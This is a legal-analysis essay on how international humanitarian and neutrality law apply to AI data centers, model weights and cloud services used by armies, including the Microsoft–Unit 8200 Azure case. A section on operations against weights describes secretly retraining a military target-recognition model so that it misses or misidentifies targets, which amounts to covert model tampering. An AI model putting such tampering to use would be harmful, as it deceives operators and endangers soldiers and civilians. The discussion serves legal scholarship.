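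Data-residency rules, which require certain data to stay in the country, can narrow the search. If such a rule applies and the army obeys it, the 30 foreign buildings can be ruled out, and the chance for each remaining building rises to 1 in 10. Rules can also be evidence that a site is not a target, as the American one was in Klonowska and Schmitt's analysis of Amazon's Gulf sites. But governments can change these rules. In February 2022, just before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine allowed government data to move to clouds abroad, so Russia could not infer from an older requirement that the data was still in Kyiv.

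Traffic patterns come closer to showing actual use. The brigade in Sävland's scenario relies on them, together with technical indicators and links between enemy command posts. Suppose the attacker looks for regular traffic between a headquarters and each of the ten buildings, and finds it at the one military site but also at 30 percent of the nine civilian ones, because soldiers also shop, bank and send messages home. The attacker should then expect 2.7 false matches alongside the true one, so a matching building has only a 27 percent chance of being the military site.

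The content of intercepted requests or answers is much better evidence of what the army is doing. If the attacker captures an officer's laptop and finds artillery plans that the service produced that morning, there is little doubt that the army is using the service. But the laptop may show only the service's name, and the service could be running in any of the ten buildings.

An insider's account can establish both facts. A technician who maintains the servers may know which hall they are in and which army unit calls when they fail. But insiders can lie or exaggerate, and some may have left the company a year ago. Suppose the attacker's source would always recognize the right building but wrongly pick out a civilian one 5 percent of the time. If the source picks out this building, and the source's errors are unrelated to the traffic pattern, the probability that it is the right one rises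 from 27 to about 88 percent.

| Evidence available | Chance that the building is the right one |
|---|---|
| Contract | 2.5% |
| Contract and residency rule | 10% |
| The same, plus matching traffic | 27% |
| The same, plus an insider's account | 88% |

The table omits the laptop because the example assumes that the army uses the software for military work. A real attacker would need the laptop to prove that. With the traffic evidence alone, the building is still probably civilian, and the presumption protects it. With an 88 percent chance that the building is military, the attacker has a plausible case, but about one such strike in eight would hit a civilian building.

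Russia's claims would need different kinds of evidence. Network operators often publish which exchanges they connect to, and traffic data can help show whether a defense ministry's messages pass through one of them. Russia might have had good evidence of New-Telco's role as an exchange. Traffic data alone would not show that Datagroup's servers processed intelligence, since the building could have been only relaying encrypted messages. Russia would have needed intercepted content, an insider or equally strong evidence to support that claim.

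### When the military use ends

An army can shut down a virtual machine in seconds, without any activity at the site that a satellite could photograph, such as trucks leaving. If the shutdown is permanent and no other military work remains, the building immediately becomes a civilian object. An intelligence archive that the army keeps there for later use is still in military use even if nobody opens it for weeks, but remnants of deleted files on a drive are not.

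A strike an hour after a secret shutdown is not necessarily unlawful, because the attacker could not have known about the shutdown. But the duty to verify continues until the attack, and attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if they learn, for example while a slow drone is still on its way, that the target is not a military objective.

Intelligence therefore goes out of date quickly. If there is a 10 percent chance each day that an army moves its work elsewhere for good, the chance that work known to be at a site today is still there after *n* days is 0.9ⁿ, or 48 percent after a week. A regular pattern can justify more confidence, because a system that has run every night for months will probably run tonight.

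As with Amazon's Bahrain region, a first strike also makes earlier information less reliable. The ministry made announcements about De Novo on September 17 and September 30. Even if the military servers it mentioned in the first announcement existed, Russia needed a current reason to believe that De Novo was still a military objective on September 30. Once Omega Telecom's center had stopped operating, any further strike on it would have needed evidence that the armed forces planned to use it again.

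### Why an attacker may not strike to find out

If an enemy's drones lose contact minutes after a strike sets a server hall on fire, the attacker has some evidence that the hall supported the drones. Iranian media said the attack on Amazon's site in Bahrain was meant to gather this kind of information.

Bombing a building to learn its role is unlawful because the attacker has to verify the target first. An attacker who does this is in doubt about the building's role and must therefore presume that it is civilian. Finding a military server in the ruins does not make the attack lawful, because the attacker did not know about the server when giving the order.

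The method is also unreliable. The army may switch to a backup so quickly that the strike has no visible effect, or its communications may fail because the same strike cut a nearby power line. An attacker who wants to know what a data center does can instead recruit an employee, intercept messages or break into the network, all of which leave the building intact if the suspicion is wrong. On Germany's view, copying data alone is not an attack, so IHL's rules on attacks would not prohibit that kind of spying.

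## Whether model weights and other software are objects

Someone who breaks into an enemy's server can erase the language model on it without damaging any hardware. How far IHL restricts this depends on two questions that lawyers dispute. The first is whether a file is an "object", because Article 52 of the Protocol protects civilian "objects". The second is whether an operation that breaks nothing physical can be an "attack", because most of the targeting rules apply only to attacks. The questions are connected because Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence, which lawyers generally take to include damaging an object. If a file is an object, erasing it counts as damage and so could be an attack.

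### The argument that objects must be tangible

The best-known argument against treating data as an object comes from the first Tallinn Manual (2013). Most of its experts relied on the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which describes an object as something "visible and tangible". Because data is neither, they concluded that it falls outside the ordinary meaning of the word. A minority objected that hackers could then delete valuable civilian records without breaking the targeting rules. The majority replied that the minority was describing the law as it ought to be, as Mačák recounts in *Military Objectives 2.0* (2015).

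The majority's view has an awkward result for military software. The experts imagined a website that passes coded messages to resistance fighters behind enemy lines. They agreed that the site contributes to military action, but they had to name the machines hosting it as the military objective. Yet an attacker would probably disable the site by flooding it with requests, without damaging any machine. If an army ran a language model, the majority would likewise have to name the server as the military objective, even if the attacker cared only about the weights.

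### Mačák's case for including data

Kubo Mačák, then a law lecturer at the University of Exeter, argued that the majority had misread the commentary. He drew on the ordinary meaning of the treaty's words, their context, and the treaty's purpose, all of which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires lawyers to consider.

He begins with the commentary's phrase "visible and tangible". A few paragraphs later, the commentary contrasts tangible things with the "general objective" of a military operation, meaning its aim. The contrast was meant to prevent an attacker from treating an aim, such as keeping up morale, as a target, because almost any building could then become one. It was not written with software in mind. The commentary appeared two years before the invention of the World Wide Web and mentions computers only twice, once in a remark that a computer's memory could now hold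 all the treaties on armed conflict.

The meaning of a treaty's words can also change. In a 2009 case about navigation rights between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that states that use a generic term in a treaty of continuing duration are presumed to expect its meaning to evolve. "Object" is a generic term, and the Protocol has no end date. Mačák adds that the French and Spanish texts use the word *bien*, meaning a good or property, which can be intangible in French-speaking legal systems such as Quebec's. This only modestly supports treating software as an object, because the Russian and Chinese texts use words that correspond to "object", and lawyers presume that all the versions mean the same.

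His argument from context is stronger. Article 52(2) refers to an object's "destruction, capture or neutralization", so an object must be something that can be destroyed, captured or neutralized. Whether a bridge is still standing is a question of fact, but the state of a population's morale has to be judged. Data resembles the bridge, because a specialist can in principle find out whether a file is intact, altered or gone.

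On the treaty's purpose, he points out that the Protocol exists to protect civilians better, and that excluding data would leave their records open to deletion. One of his examples is weak. In April 2013, Syrian hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and American shares briefly lost $136 billion in value. This was closer to propaganda, because the hackers destroyed no one's data. His example of altered hospital records shows a real danger, but the two sides don't disagree about it, because states that exclude data still regard an operation as an attack if they expect it to injure people. The dispute matters most for tax, banking and company records, whose loss can ruin people without injuring them.

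### Schmitt's replies

Michael Schmitt, who chaired the Tallinn group, answered Mačák and another critic in the same journal (Schmitt 2015, *The Notion of ‘Objects’ during Cyber Operations*). According to CCDCOE, he wrote that the phrase "visible and tangible" had influenced the experts' conclusion but had not determined it. If so, Mačák's reading of the commentary weakens the majority's position less than it first appears to. Defenders of that position emphasize what the drafters understood by "object" in the 1970s and deny that the meaning has since changed.

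Schmitt had already raised two practical objections, which Mačák tries to answer. The first is that destroying data without physical consequences resembles psychological operations, such as broadcasts urging soldiers to desert, which the targeting rules do not cover. Mačák replies that morale is subjective, while investigators can check whether someone has destroyed data. He also cites Noam Lubell, another scholar, who points out that psychological operations aim to convince people, not to harm them.

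Schmitt's second objection is that the wider reading covers too much, because it would make deleting a harmless email an unlawful attack on a civilian object, and states would not accept that. Mačák compares the email to a paper letter. Deliberately burning one harmless civilian letter is probably unlawful already, but this does not burden armies because they hardly ever set out to burn a letter. Letters burn when an army shells a post office occupied by enemy troops, and the rule of proportionality covers that loss.

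The comparison works less well for hackers, who often intend to delete a particular file. They might erase the access log on a civilian server to hide their route into a military network. If every file is an object, erasing that log is an attack on a civilian object, even if nobody would ever have read the log. A state that wants to protect civilian data without prohibiting such deletions needs a way to distinguish important data from trivial data.

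### Positions between the two

Heather Harrison Dinniss, the other critic Schmitt answered, separates code from content. According to Mačák, she limits her argument to "operational-level data", the programs that make a machine work, and leaves out content such as the text of a letter. He objects that this limit excludes weapons inventories, which an army might well want to destroy, and tax records, which civilians need.

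The ICRC instead looks at how much civilians depend on the data. It regards the question as unresolved but says that leaving out "essential civilian data" would create "an important protection gap". Its examples include medical records, bank accounts, companies' client files and election lists. In its 2019 position, France also protects "content data", which Dinniss leaves out.

Another possible compromise relies on the opening words of the definition in Article 52(2), "In so far as objects are concerned", which imply that some military objectives are not objects. Data might then be a military objective without being an object. Mačák rejects this because the military objectives that are not objects are people. Whether a person can be attacked depends on whether they are a combatant or are taking a direct part in hostilities, and neither test makes sense for a file.

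### What states have said

*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a paper for UNIDIR (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), reports that 36 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025. Only 11 states have addressed whether data is an object. Seven treat it as one, two do not, and two want further study. Twelve states interpret "attack" broadly, six require physical effects or something equivalent, and six leave its meaning open.

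The table combines the states that Biggio and Kastelic identify with those that CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* lists on data.

| Question | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Can data be an object? | Chile, Denmark, Israel | Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Romania |
| Can an operation be an attack without physical effects? | Australia, Czech Republic, Denmark, Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom | Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Pakistan, Slovenia |

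The table names one more state on each side of the data question than Biggio and Kastelic count, probably because the two sources draw on different documents. Norway's view, for instance, comes from a 2013 military manual, and Chile's from a reply to a questionnaire. Some positions are tentative. Romania calls its view preliminary, and Finland's statement mentions "civilian data" next to "civilian services", which are not objects in the ordinary sense. Israel is much clearer, writing that "only tangible things can constitute objects". The most recent dated statement on data in either source is Colombia's, from 2025.

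Seven of these states answer both questions, each the same way. The law does not require the two answers to match. A state could deny that weights are an object and still regard crashing the server as an attack, because the server is an object.

Israel is the only main party to the 2026 wars that appears in the table. Neither source lists the United States, Russia, Ukraine or Iran as having taken a position on data, so anyone applying the law to those wars has little guidance from the states involved.

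International judges could settle the question but have not yet done so. In March 2023, the Human Rights Center at Berkeley's law school asked the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) to charge five Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine as war crimes. Lindsay Freeman, who works at the center, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Accountability for Cyber War Crimes* (2023) that the court should treat data as an object, because otherwise a will or medical file would be protected on paper but not in digital form. Russia had used more than 15 types of wiper (malware that destroys data), and Freeman thought that this experience might lead to a consensus. Three years later there is still no consensus, and only 11 states are on record on the question.

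The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) took no position on either dispute, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The office issued the final policy on December 3, 2025. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law, the policy addresses AI, and the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, applies fully to conduct in cyberspace. The summary mentions no decision on data. Experts preparing a third edition of the Tallinn Manual could change the majority view, but only states can make law.

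### Model weights under each view

The states' examples are mostly bank, tax and medical records. Model weights are also data, but they work more like machine parts, because changing them changes what the model does.

| View | Are model weights an object? |
|---|---|
| Only tangible things (Tallinn majority, Israel, Denmark) | No, although the drive that holds them is |
| Code but not content (Dinniss) | Probably |
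| Essential civilian data (ICRC) | If civilians depend on them |
| All data (Mačák) | Yes |

Weights should count as operational data, although they do not fit easily into either of Dinniss's categories, content and operational data. They resemble content because a program reads them much as a music player reads a song, and the same short program can run many different sets of weights. But nobody opens the file to read it, and its only purpose is to make the system behave in a certain way. In that respect, weights are more like the table of numbers that a car engine's computer uses to set how much fuel to inject, which a mechanic would regard as part of the engine.

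The same distinction would probably exclude a model's training data from counting as an object. If an army spent a year labeling drone images and then trained a model on them, the weights would be an object but the images would not, even if the images were harder to replace.

Under the ICRC's approach, weights that a hospital uses to read scans or a bank uses to detect fraud would be strong candidates for protection. A model that writes dialogue for a video game probably would not qualify. But the ICRC's category concerns protection and cannot define "object" on its own, because a file does not become an object when a hospital starts to rely on it. If the hospital's weights are an object, an identical copy on an army's server must be one too, and the copy's use then determines whether it is civilian or military.

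Weights exist physically, as electrical charges in a drive or a memory chip, but a lawyer would have trouble avoiding the dispute by arguing that erasing them damages a tangible thing. The drive works as well after the deletion as before, and its charges change whenever anyone saves a file, so if that change were damage, ordinary use would damage every computer.

If weights are an object, that object could be one stored copy or the model in general, meaning every copy of the same numbers. Mačák's reasoning suggests it is the single copy. He counts data as an object because someone can destroy it and others can verify the destruction, and deleting one file destroys only that copy. An army's copy can therefore be a military objective while a school's identical copy is a civilian object.

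### When a loss of functionality is an attack

A server can stop working without any damage to its parts. Mačák reports that most of the 2013 Tallinn experts counted such a loss of functionality as damage only if restoring the system required replacing physical components. Israel counts the loss only if physical damage causes it or is expected to follow from it. Biggio and Kastelic give the example of hackers who cut the power to a military airfield and expect an aircraft to crash as a result. New Zealand includes losses "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack", which Biggio and Kastelic take to mean permanent and irreversible losses.

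France sets a much lower threshold. It regards an operation as an attack if the equipment no longer provides its intended service, "whether temporarily or permanently, reversibly or not". Costa Rica says that using ransomware to encrypt an enemy's data could be an attack. Pakistan says that even trying to delete or manipulate data that critical infrastructure needs is an attack.

Both approaches give strange results for AI services. If hackers crash an army's language model and the army's engineers restart it ten minutes later, the crash is an attack under France's wording. The same wording would seem to cover a brief interruption of a television broadcast, which Schmitt thought plainly lawful. Under the Tallinn majority's test, burning out a cooling fan counts as damage because someone has to replace the fan, but erasing the only copy of a model that took months to train does not, because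 a retrained model will run on the same hardware.

### Four operations against a model

The table shows how three views apply to operations against weights. The view in the first column requires physical effects, the view in the second treats a loss of functionality as sufficient, and the view in the third treats data as an object.

| Operation | Physical effects required | Loss of functionality is enough | Data is an object |
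|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the weights | Only if injury or physical damage should follow | Yes, if the service should stop | Yes |
| Corrupting the weights | Only if injury or physical damage should follow | Yes, if the service should fail | Yes |
| Copying the weights | No | No | Probably not |
| Secretly retraining the model | Only if injury or physical damage should follow | Arguable, because the model still runs | Yes, because it alters the file |

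Deleting the file that holds a model's weights does not always stop the service. The chips use a copy of the weights in their own memory, so the deletion may have no effect until someone restarts the system. If engineers replace the file before then, the service continues without interruption. A state whose test for an attack is loss of functionality would have to ask whether the intruder expected an interruption, but one that regards the file as an object could call the deletion an attack without asking this.

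An intruder who corrupts a model's weights changes some of the numbers in them. Large random changes usually turn the model's answers into nonsense, which the operators will notice and can fix by loading a clean copy. The consequences depend on what the model is used for. If it calculates drug doses and the intruder expects wrong doses to reach patients, the operation is an attack even under Israel's view, because injury is foreseeable.

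Copying is the easiest of the four to classify. Germany has said that copying data is not an attack, and even Mačák, who takes a broad view of what counts as an object, accepts that misappropriating data might not count as harm. Article 52(2) does mention "capture", but capturing a tank takes it away from its owner, and copying a file does not. Biggio and Kastelic note that armed forces may direct cyber espionage even at civilians. A state at war could therefore copy a civilian company's weights without breaking the rules on attacks.

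Copying can still have greater military consequences than deletion. An army that has copied its enemy's target-recognition model can run it thousands of times to find out which camouflage the model fails to detect. The enemy may never learn why its drones are missing vehicles. If the intruder also erases the original, the deletion needs its own assessment.

Secret retraining is the hardest case. Suppose intruders retrain an army's target-recognition model slightly so that it fails to detect one type of armored vehicle, then replace the original weights with the altered ones. The model still responds to every request and passes routine checks. Under France's test, one could say that it no longer provides the service the army wanted, or that it still provides most of it. The case is clearer under Mačák's view, because he regards altering data as harm in most cases.

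If an attack requires physical effects, whether the retraining is an attack depends on what the intruders expect the altered model to cause. Making the model overlook tanks is much like camouflaging them, which few lawyers would call an attack. Making it mistake the army's own trucks for enemy trucks could lead the army's gunners to fire on their comrades. If the intruders expect that, the retraining is an attack on every view. If they make the model mistake civilian buses for tanks, they are using the enemy's guns to kill civilians, which is unlawful whether or not the model file counts as an object.

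Intruders might also retrain a public chatbot to slip political messages into its answers. CCDCOE discusses a similar case, in which rebels wipe a state press agency's servers and replace its websites with calls to defect. If data is an object, the rebels' operation looks like an unlawful attack on a civilian object. But CCDCOE suggests that long and unopposed practice may have created an exception in customary law for psychological operations. Retraining a chatbot to spread propaganda could fall under that exception, if it exists.

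Allies may classify the same operation differently. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), two Dutch officers describe two states that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. One regards the operation as an attack, so it must verify its targets and weigh civilian harm, while the other does not consider itself bound by those rules. The officers warn that states may design operations to stay just below the threshold of an attack. Secret retraining would suit such a state because the victim's system keeps running.

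### What each side has to accept

If weights are not an object, the targeting rules do not protect civilian models from deletion. According to CCDCOE's analysis, the rule of distinction would then prohibit deleting neither warships' readiness data nor a civilian registry of citizens. Under these rules, an army could delete the model that a country's schools use for tutoring, but could not burn the schools' textbooks. If the army bombed the data center instead, it would have to count damage to civilian hardware when judging proportionality, but not the loss of the weights.

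Some protection remains even if software is not an object. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and Israel accepts that its duty to respect medical units does not depend on the meaning of "object". The Tallinn experts agreed that patients' medical data is protected whether or not deleting it is an attack. The medical rules might protect a hospital's diagnostic model, but they would not protect a bank's or a school's.

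Article 48 of the Protocol may offer wider protection, because it requires the parties to direct their "operations" only against military objectives. An intruder who wipes a school's model has to operate on the school's server, which is a tangible civilian object. On that reasoning, the operation violates Article 48 even if the weights are not an object and nothing in the server breaks. Biggio and Kastelic are inconsistent about this. They write that the principle of distinction covers operations below the level of an attack, but when they discuss deletion under the narrow view, they say that only the duty of constant care and any special protections still apply. Read this way, Article 48 could bind Denmark, which has joined the Protocol. It may not bind Israel, which has not joined, because lawyers dispute whether the rule on operations is customary law.

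If weights are an object, a model in military use can itself become a military objective. The copy of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks could be one if it was sorting intelligence and deleting that copy would bring a definite advantage. A model built only to find enemy radars would be military by nature. If one copy serves both a bank's customers and a brigade's staff, an attacker cannot delete only the military part, because every request uses the same weights. The whole copy could then be a military objective, and the attacker would have to consider the harm to the bank's customers under the rule of proportionality.

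Recognizing the weights as an object could also protect the building that houses them. When an attacker can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires attacking the one that endangers civilians least. Biggio and Kastelic conclude that if data is an object, an attacker may have to delete it instead of destroying the data center. But deletion may not offer a similar advantage against an army that can reload its model in an hour, since that army loses much less from a deletion than from a bomb.

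Treating model weights as objects burdens armed forces less than it may seem to. Under Article 52(2), an enemy would have to show that an army's model contributes to military action and that deleting it would bring a definite advantage, which is doubtful when the army has other copies. If weights are not objects, the enemy may delete the model without meeting this test. The wider view therefore makes military models no easier to delete lawfully, and it gives civilian models more protection. It mainly restricts hackers who want to delete unimportant civilian files, and states could ease that restriction by protecting only data that matters to civilians, as the ICRC's approach suggests.

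## Copies, open-weight models and services run from other countries

The Article 52(2) test works best when an object is in one place and losing it leaves the enemy worse off. Even if every state agreed that a model's weights are an object, an attacker would still have to identify which object to attack. An army might run one of a thousand identical copies, while hospitals, banks and universities run the rest. Or it might have no copy and send its queries to a model in a country that has stayed out of the war.

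### One file or every copy

Suppose an army holds 20 of the 1,000 copies of a model, and the publisher lets anyone download another. If each file counts as a separate object, each of the army's 20 can make an effective contribution to military action. But deleting one achieves very little, because the army's engineers will load another.

Deleting all 20 of the army's copies is hardly better. If hackers have a 99 percent chance of deleting any given copy, and their failures are independent, they have an 82 percent chance of deleting all 20. Even if they succeed, the army can download another copy. To deprive the army of the model permanently, the hackers would have to delete all 1,000 copies, including 980 that belong to civilians. Their chance of doing so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

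Deleting a copy of a model can still help an attacker if it happens at the right moment, even though the army can replace the copy. A unit with a poor connection might need an hour to download a new one, and its enemy might attack during that hour.

If the object is instead the model as a whole, destroying it would bring a large military advantage. But under the prevailing view of buildings, military use of one part makes the whole building a lawful target. If the same rule applied to models, a hospital's copy would lose protection even if no armed force had ever used that copy. Lawyers do not treat physical goods this way. An army's use of a popular make of pickup truck does not make every truck of that make a military objective. It is therefore better to treat each file as a separate object, which Mačák's reasoning also supports, even though destroying a single file would bring almost no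 military advantage.

The test works much better for a model that only the army has. Suppose its engineers train the public model further on their own drone images and keep three copies of the result. An attacker who deletes all three in one operation could set the army's drone program back by weeks, and no civilian would lose anything. Sometimes the army's changes are in a small separate file that the software combines with the public weights, and the attacker can then delete only that file.

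### Open-weight models in military hands

The thousand-copy example applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By late 2026, the best of them are only some months behind the best models whose weights companies don't release, so an army that chooses one loses little capability.

Armed forces have been interested in open-weight models for years. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. The research paper describing ChatBIT does not show that any unit used it in operations. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could not take back files already downloaded. Days after the report, Meta allowed American defense agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

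The publisher of an open-weight model usually cannot tell who is running it. Microsoft (2025) similarly said, in a statement on its work for Israel, that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. An attacker who wants evidence of military use therefore usually has to find it inside the army rather than in the publisher's records.

The publisher's servers are a poor target once the army has its copy, because they then contribute no more to military action than a cluster that has finished training, unless the army depends on them for regular updates. An attacker might tamper with the public file so that the next download is faulty, but the faulty file would also reach every civilian who downloads it. If data counts as an object, the public file would normally be a civilian object, and damaging it would be unlawful even if the attacker hoped a soldier would download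 it next.

### Why attackers turn to the chips

A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. The hardware is much harder to replace. According to The Intercept, Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips in an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana. According to DIESL, Yandex may need about six months to replace its damaged equipment, at a time of record hardware prices. It will reportedly not restore some of the capacity.

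Under the second part of the test, an attack is easier to justify if the enemy cannot easily replace what it destroys. Weights are rarely hard to replace but chips may be, so an attacker who takes the law seriously will find it easier to justify bombing a data center than deleting the weights. Yet civilians often share the chips, while the weights could belong to the army alone. Buzatu warns that shared commercial clouds may become more plausible targets as they support more military AI. Iranian drones hit Amazon sites that host this kind of cloud. According to Abuwasel, the Revolutionary Guards cited the sites' role in supporting American military and intelligence networks, but several banks also suffered outages.

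Destroying one copy of a model, like burning one copy of a field manual, does not deprive an army of it, so an attacker would do better to bomb the chips that run the model or the press that prints the manual. But a press is no longer worth bombing once it has printed enough copies, while a model needs chips every time it answers a question. An attacker therefore has a reason to target the chips for as long as the army uses the model.

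Several things limit this pressure. The attacker must still show that a particular building does military work, and spare computing capacity elsewhere can remove the advantage of destroying it. The Indiana site would not qualify as a military objective merely because it once helped to train Claude. Many open-weight models are small enough to run on a laptop. If an army runs one on its own laptops, the attacker has no reason to bomb a data center to stop it, and the laptops are military equipment that few civilians use.

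### Unit 8200 and Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands

An army that rents its AI from abroad relies on hardware outside its borders. The best-documented example is Israel's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Sources told the newspaper that the archive was in a Dutch data center, and that the unit appeared to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the report. They said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*.

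Microsoft had already reviewed Israel's use of its products and found no breach of its terms when it opened a second review on August 15. On September 25, the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had "ceased and disabled" some cloud storage and AI services for an unnamed unit of Israel's defense ministry. Just Security dates the cut-off to October, but Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms the September 25 announcement. According to Davies and Abraham's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026), the review ended in June 2026 with its factual findings unchanged.

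The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, without opening the ministry's files. They found that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft acted because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, not because of IHL or Dutch neutrality. It continued to sell the ministry other services, including cloud computing and AI translation.

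While the Dutch data center held the archive, it could have met the first part of the test for a military objective if the unit used the calls to plan operations, because processing military intelligence is one of the clearest forms of effective contribution. The second part depends on who the attacker is. Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, when the archive may already have been in the Netherlands. Destroying it then might have hindered Israel in Gaza, but recordings of Palestinian calls would have been of little use against Iran. Iran would have needed to show how losing them would affect Israel's military operations, and the unit later moved the data quickly, which suggests that copying it was not difficult.

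### What a neutral state has to prevent

Even a clear military objective in the Netherlands would have raised another problem, because the Netherlands was not at war with Iran. The law of neutrality governs relations between states at war and states that stay out. It does not apply in the same way to a conflict between a state and an armed group, so it is hard to apply to the fighting between Israel and Hamas.

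Much of neutrality law comes from Hague Convention V of 1907, which makes neutral territory inviolable. The Emirates and Bahrain have not joined the convention, but many scholars regard neutrality law as customary and so binding on every state, according to Lawfare. A neutral state must stay out of the fighting and treat both sides impartially. It must also stop the warring parties from using its territory in ways the convention forbids, such as moving troops across it.

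The convention was written with telegraph lines in mind, but three of its rules could apply to a rented model. A neutral state need not stop an army from using public or private telegraph and telephone cables (Article 8), or stop the export of weapons or anything else useful to an army (Article 7). However, an army may not set up a radio station on neutral territory to communicate with its forces (Article 3).

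| Arrangement in the neutral state | Closest rule | Must the neutral state stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cables carry an army's requests to a model elsewhere | Article 8, on cables | No |
| A company exports chips to the army | Article 7, on exports | No |
| A commercial AI service answers the army and everyone else | No rule fits exactly | States disagree |
| The army sets up its own server hall to communicate with its forces | Article 3, on radio stations | Probably |

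The third arrangement is the most common. Article 8 fits it poorly, because a cable delivers a message unchanged while a model processes it. Exports are a better comparison, since a company that may sell shells to an army should arguably be free to sell it translations. But the comparison is imperfect, because a shell leaves the neutral country before anyone fires it, while the army can keep using a model hosted on neutral territory throughout the war.

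The national positions in CCDCOE's *Neutrality* differ. France says that a neutral state must prevent warring states from using digital infrastructure on its territory, except for communication. The Czech Republic also forbids military use but makes an exception for public networks such as the internet. A chatbot open to any paying customer might fall within that exception, although the wording seems to concern networks and not the services that run on them. Switzerland specifies only that a neutral state must keep warring states out of its own military networks. Israel doubts whether the rules on neutral territory apply to cyber operations at all.

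A neutral state can prevent only what it knows about. Austria says that always knowing how other states use its infrastructure would require excessive monitoring and might violate human rights. Its duty as a neutral state covers activities of which it "has become or should have become aware". Microsoft's first review found no breach in Israel's use of its products, so the Dutch government could hardly have been expected to find one sooner.

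The duty of impartiality also affects how a neutral state may respond. In 2019, the Netherlands said that a neutral state may not deny one side access to its IT systems while allowing the other side to use them. Microsoft made the cut-off decision itself, so it was not an act of the Dutch state. However, the 1907 convention requires neutral states to see that private owners of cables are impartial too. If AI services are treated like cables, a host state might have to object when a company serves one army and refuses its enemy. States have not said whether they would apply the rule this way, and it would be odd if a company's ban on mass surveillance put its host's neutrality at risk.

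### Why a military objective abroad is not open to attack

Ukraine moved data abroad to protect it from Russian missiles. Within months of Russia's invasion in 2022, officials hurriedly moved essential state systems to American cloud services, and Ukraine's largest bank reportedly followed, according to DIESL. An American provider may store such data in Europe as well as in the United States. Most government data, such as land and tax records, makes no effective contribution to military action wherever it is stored.

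Suppose, though, that Ukraine's army also ran its targeting software in a data center in a country that was not at war with Russia. The building could meet both parts of the Article 52(2) test, but that alone would not give Russia the right to bomb it. The test only separates lawful targets from unlawful ones within a war, so meeting it does not permit a state to use force against a country it is at peace with.

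That permission would have to come from the UN Charter, which allows force only in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. Hosting a server is not normally an armed attack. Opinio Juris' *Gulf States and Iran* (2026) argues that a state that has kept its neutrality in good faith has a right to defend itself against an armed attack. Russia could therefore give the state hosting the data center a lawful reason to fight back by bombing it. Austria adds that a neutral state's duties of neutrality end as soon as it suffers an armed attack.

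A host state can lose some of its protection by taking part in an aggressor's war. In the second part of its series, Opinio Juris cites a 1974 UN resolution that treats a state as an aggressor if it lets another state use its territory to commit aggression against a third. The obvious case is an airbase from which the other state's bombers take off. A computing center that steers missiles during an aggressive war would be closer to this case than one that stores a copy of an army's personnel files. Under the resolution, the host must also have allowed the use, which is hard to show if it did not know what a customer was doing.

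Traditional neutrality law offers a lesser remedy. If a neutral state fails to end a serious breach of its neutrality, the injured side may use force to end it. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies this rule to cyber infrastructure, but CCDCOE notes that any such measure must also comply with the UN Charter. In an article on naval blockades, Just Security warns that military manuals may appear to justify operations that the Charter forbids. Before using force, the injured side would at least have to ask the neutral state to act. In the Azure case, publicity and the company's terms of service ended some of the use without force.

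Neutrality may also restrict cyber operations that do no physical damage. Several states, including Costa Rica and Switzerland, say that warring parties may not direct cyber operations against infrastructure in neutral territory. Deleting an army's archive from a Dutch server could therefore violate Dutch neutrality, even if the archive was a military objective and the operation harmed nobody else.

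UNIDIR worries that armies will feel compelled to strike far from the battlefield to cut their enemies off from cloud services. A court might find that such a strike was an unlawful use of force even though it hit a military objective.

### When a supplier switches off access

An army that lays mines across a runway neutralizes the airfield in the sense of Article 52(2), even if the tarmac is intact. It is less clear whether a supplier neutralizes anything by switching off a customer's access.

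When Microsoft disabled the Israeli unit's services, it ended one customer's access, and the servers stayed in place and kept working for other customers. If the object was a server or a file of weights, the company did not put it out of use. But the treaty also covers partial neutralization, which could include a server that has stopped its military work while continuing its civilian work.

Microsoft did not legally need to show that anything was a military objective, because it was not fighting the war and refusing to serve a customer is not an act of violence. A government at war would not need to show this either if it ordered its own companies to stop serving the enemy, because such an order is closer to an embargo than to an attack.

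The result would be different if an enemy broke into the cloud and locked the army out. On the ICRC view, commanders must consider this gentler alternative to bombing. On a broad view of "attack", the operation would need a lawful target, and partial neutralization of the server describes well what the hackers intend. Unlike a bomb, a hacker or supplier can single out one customer's account, which may be the only way to separate military from civilian use. When a government buys an ordinary commercial service, the two may be separable only at the level of the end user, according to *In the Line of Fire* (O'Grady, 2026).

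How much the enemy gains from a cut-off depends on when it happens. Unit 8200 appears to have removed its archive weeks before Microsoft acted, so it may have lost little more than convenience. A brigade that loses its only planning model on the morning of an offensive would lose much more. Whatever the timing, a data center that has permanently lost its only military customer is a civilian object again.

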